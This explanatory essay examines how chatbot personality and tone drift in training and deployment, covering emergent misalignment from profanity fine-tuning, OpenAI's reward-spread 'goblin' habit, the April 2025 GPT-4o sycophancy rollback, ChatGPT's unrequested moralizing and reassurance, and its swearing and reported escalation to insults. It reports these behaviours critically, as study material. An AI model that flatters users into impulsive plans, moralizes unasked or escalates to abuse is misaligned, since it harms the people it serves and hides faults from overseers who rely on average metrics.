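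*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that training on profanity did mostly mild damage. Of the 75 replies that an automatic grader had rated worst, the researcher judged only about 10 clearly malicious and described the rest as fitting somebody who swears a lot. This was one person's reading of one small model's replies, and the screening was imperfect. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, an equally informal experiment, reports that training on scatological text also led to wider misbehavior.

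ChatGPT provides better evidence that a playful style can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The company traced much of this to Nerdy, a personality setting with a playful system prompt. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", a rate per reply nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

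The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also trained the models with a reward for sounding nerdy. This reward favored replies that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. It applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Some of the model's replies then became training examples for later models, which could reinforce the habit.

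OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor.

A mention of a goblin in an answer about eggs is harmless, but the same mechanism could offend people if it occurred with ChatGPT's Cynical setting. A reward for sarcasm might make replies slightly more sarcastic for people who never chose that setting. OpenAI hasn't reported that this happened. No one seems to have published a test of whether training for sarcasm spreads in this way, although the sarcastic models that Maiya and colleagues released would make such a test fairly easy.

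Developers may be able to catch some unwanted changes in tone before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. A developer can measure how far each training example pushes the model along such a direction and flag the ones most likely to shift its personality. This could help with sarcasm, but developers would first have to decide to look for it.

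### What developers measure

OpenAI checks a new version of ChatGPT with prepared tests, hands-on trials by staff and comparison tests on a small number of users. Developers can also look at how long people stay and what they complain about. All of these can miss an insult:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss about offense |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The reactions of users who click | Offended users may just leave, and a thumbs-down could also mean that the answer was wrong |
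| Comparison tests | Which version does better on average | A few people's bad experience can disappear in the average |
| Retention | Whether people stay or return | People may put up with a tone because they need the help |
| Automated evaluations | Scores on prepared conversations | They mostly detect faults that somebody thought to test for |
| Trials by staff | How the assistant feels to experienced testers | Testers know what the character is supposed to be like |
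| Complaints | What bothered people enough to write | They don't show how many others felt the same or didn't mind |

Ratings may even favor less accurate personas, since Naveed and Fain's participants found the most accurate one the least respectful. Retention can also mislead, because the companion that hinted it had one more thing to say kept people longest and provoked few hostile reactions.

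Automated graders also have biases about tone. In the profanity experiment, the grader gave replies lower scores for swearing even after the researcher instructed it to judge only substance. Wang and Potts's condescension detector had a similar problem with jokes.

A more direct method would be to ask some users, soon after a joke, whether they noticed it and whether it felt respectful. The developer could then report the share who felt insulted as well as the average score. This would be imperfect too, since the question might make people reconsider a remark they had ignored.

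Experimenters often rely on averages too. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025), presented at the CHI conference in 2026, tested three intensities of personality in one assistant. In the experiment, 150 Americans spent up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with a GPT-4o chatbot whose instructions set five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) all to low, all to medium or all to high.

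The medium version did best on average. Its median score for likeability was 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the low version and 4.3 for the high one. It scored significantly higher than the low version on all six measures: intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, intention to adopt, trust and likeability. It scored significantly higher than the high version only on intelligence and likeability, although the abstract says it significantly outperformed both extremes.

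The experiment didn't vary humor, so developers can't conclude from it that humor should be set to medium too. The low version was meant to be disagreeable, disorganized and anxious, not just plain or reserved, and few people want those traits in a travel agent. The study supports avoiding an overdone personality, but it can't show how many jokes to make or how many users will feel insulted by them.

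### When does a joke pay?

The share of people who feel insulted matters because an insult can cost far more than a joke gains. The following example is invented. Suppose an assistant jokes about a user's eggs. The joke gains g if the user enjoys it and costs l if they read it as contempt. If p is the share of users who misread it, and everybody else enjoys it, the average value of the joke is

(1 − p)g − pl

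This is above zero only if

p < g / (g + l)

If being treated with contempt is 19 times as bad as the joke is good (l = 19g), the limit is 1/20, so the joke is worth making if fewer than 5% of users misread it.

The limit is lower in practice because many users will neither enjoy the joke nor mind it. If only half enjoy it, the gain is 0.5g, and the joke is worth making only if fewer than about 2.6% misread it.

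Suppose that 4% misread the joke and everybody else enjoys it. The average gain is 0.2g, so a developer who looks only at the average would keep the joke. But if the assistant tells it ten million times a day, it leaves somebody feeling despised 400,000 times a day. The scale doesn't change whether the total effect is positive, but it makes it harder to dismiss the people the joke hurts as a few unlucky cases.

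The risk may also fall mostly on one group. The 4% could consist of 90% of users who misread the joke 2% of the time and 10% who misread it 22% of the time, perhaps because they are using their second language:

| Group | Share of users | Misreading rate | Average value of the joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 90% | 2% | +0.6g |
| Higher-risk group | 10% | 22% | −3.4g |
| Everyone | 100% | 4% | +0.2g |

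The joke would look like a success in a comparison test because the small gains of most users add up to more than the larger losses of the others. The developer could do better by making the joke clearer or by saving it for people who have joked first, but only after measuring the groups separately. The developer would also have to identify the groups without guessing from somebody's name or accent that they can't take a joke.

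Repetition makes matters worse. If a user gets one joke a day and has a 4% chance of misreading each, the chance of at least one misreading in 30 days is

1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 71%

This assumes that the chances are independent, which is too simple. A user who likes the first ten jokes will probably understand the eleventh, and a user who felt insulted may hear contempt in everything the AI says the next day.

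The hardest number to find is l, the loss from an insult. If a company counted only lost subscriptions, it would record almost no loss from insulting a user who can't easily switch to another assistant. But the insult may be worse for that user than for someone who could leave, because they have to keep using the assistant.

### Four days of flattery

OpenAI's average test results were favorable when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but the update caused ChatGPT to flatter users and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

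By OpenAI's account, the new version did well on the prepared tests, and users who tried it in comparison tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers said it felt "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, for which the company had no launch test. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it decided to launch.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* reported that the chief executive had promised a fix.

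OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

The company promised to let concerns about personality block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes are sensible, though people who volunteer to test a chatbot may be harder to offend than other users.

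OpenAI was unusually open about its mistake, but its account leaves out who made the final decision, how many users were in the comparison test and how strongly they preferred the new version. So outsiders can't tell whether the evidence for launching was strong or the company gave too much weight to a slight preference. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default couldn't suit them all.

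### Making ChatGPT less "cringe"

After complaints about too little warmth, users objected in early 2026 that ChatGPT comforted people who hadn't asked for comfort. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less 'cringe' with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) described a growing number of users who found it stiff and overbearing in everyday conversations.

OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 3, 2026) that the previous model could seem "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about people's intentions or emotions. It said the new model would moralize less and use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

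It illustrated the change with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model's reply began with reassurance that the user wasn't broken. Unrequested reassurance like this can sound condescending to someone who wasn't upset. The new model's reply began with the point that many people, including smart and attractive ones, struggle with dating there.

OpenAI presents the new reply as getting straight to the answer. The reply drops the opening line but still includes the reassurance that there usually isn't anything wrong with such people, and later that the user "might not be the problem" and that this is "Not a personal failure". The example mostly shows reassurance becoming less abrupt, not disappearing. OpenAI also chose the example, so we can't tell from it how much the tone changed in ordinary use.

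The company said it made the change because of user feedback, but it did not say how many complaints it had received or give any figures for tone. It did give figures for accuracy, including a 26.8% drop in the rate of invented facts on high-stakes questions when the model could search the web. It may have measured tone privately, but readers have only its description and a few samples. It also did not say who approved the new style or whether users had compared the two versions without knowing which was which.

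OpenAI admitted that the style could still sound stilted or too literal in some languages, including Japanese and Korean. Less than two weeks later, it changed the model again to reduce teaser-style phrasing.

### Unexpected swearing

In August 2026, users reported that ChatGPT had started swearing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a chat about the animated series *Jujutsu Kaisen* in which ChatGPT used the f-word to stress how awful a character's behavior was. The writer had already used milder language, such as "God damn", but says ChatGPT was the first to use the stronger word.

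This insulted only a fictional character, so it was irreverent rather than disrespectful. Some people would enjoy it because it sounds like a friend talking about television. Others would be embarrassed if it appeared on a screen at work, and a parent might object however friendly it was.

ChatGPT may have been matching the writer's tone. OpenAI's rules at the time discouraged swearing unless it clearly fit, but they also let the assistant speak more casually when the user did. A model could therefore respond to "God damn" with stronger language than the user's.

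Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT can escalate in this way. OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes Lancaster University research in which sustained hostility led the model to produce insults and threats. However, an AI system wrote the summary, and the finding may not apply to a chat about a cartoon, which isn't hostile. Saved memories, a personality setting or a change in training could also explain the swearing. So could chance, since people who see one report start noticing examples of their own.

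This is the least documented of the three episodes. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often ChatGPT swore before and after the reports, or whether anyone had decided to allow more swearing and on what evidence. The company could answer much of this by counting swear words in each model version's replies to users who hadn't sworn first, similar to the count it had already done for goblins.
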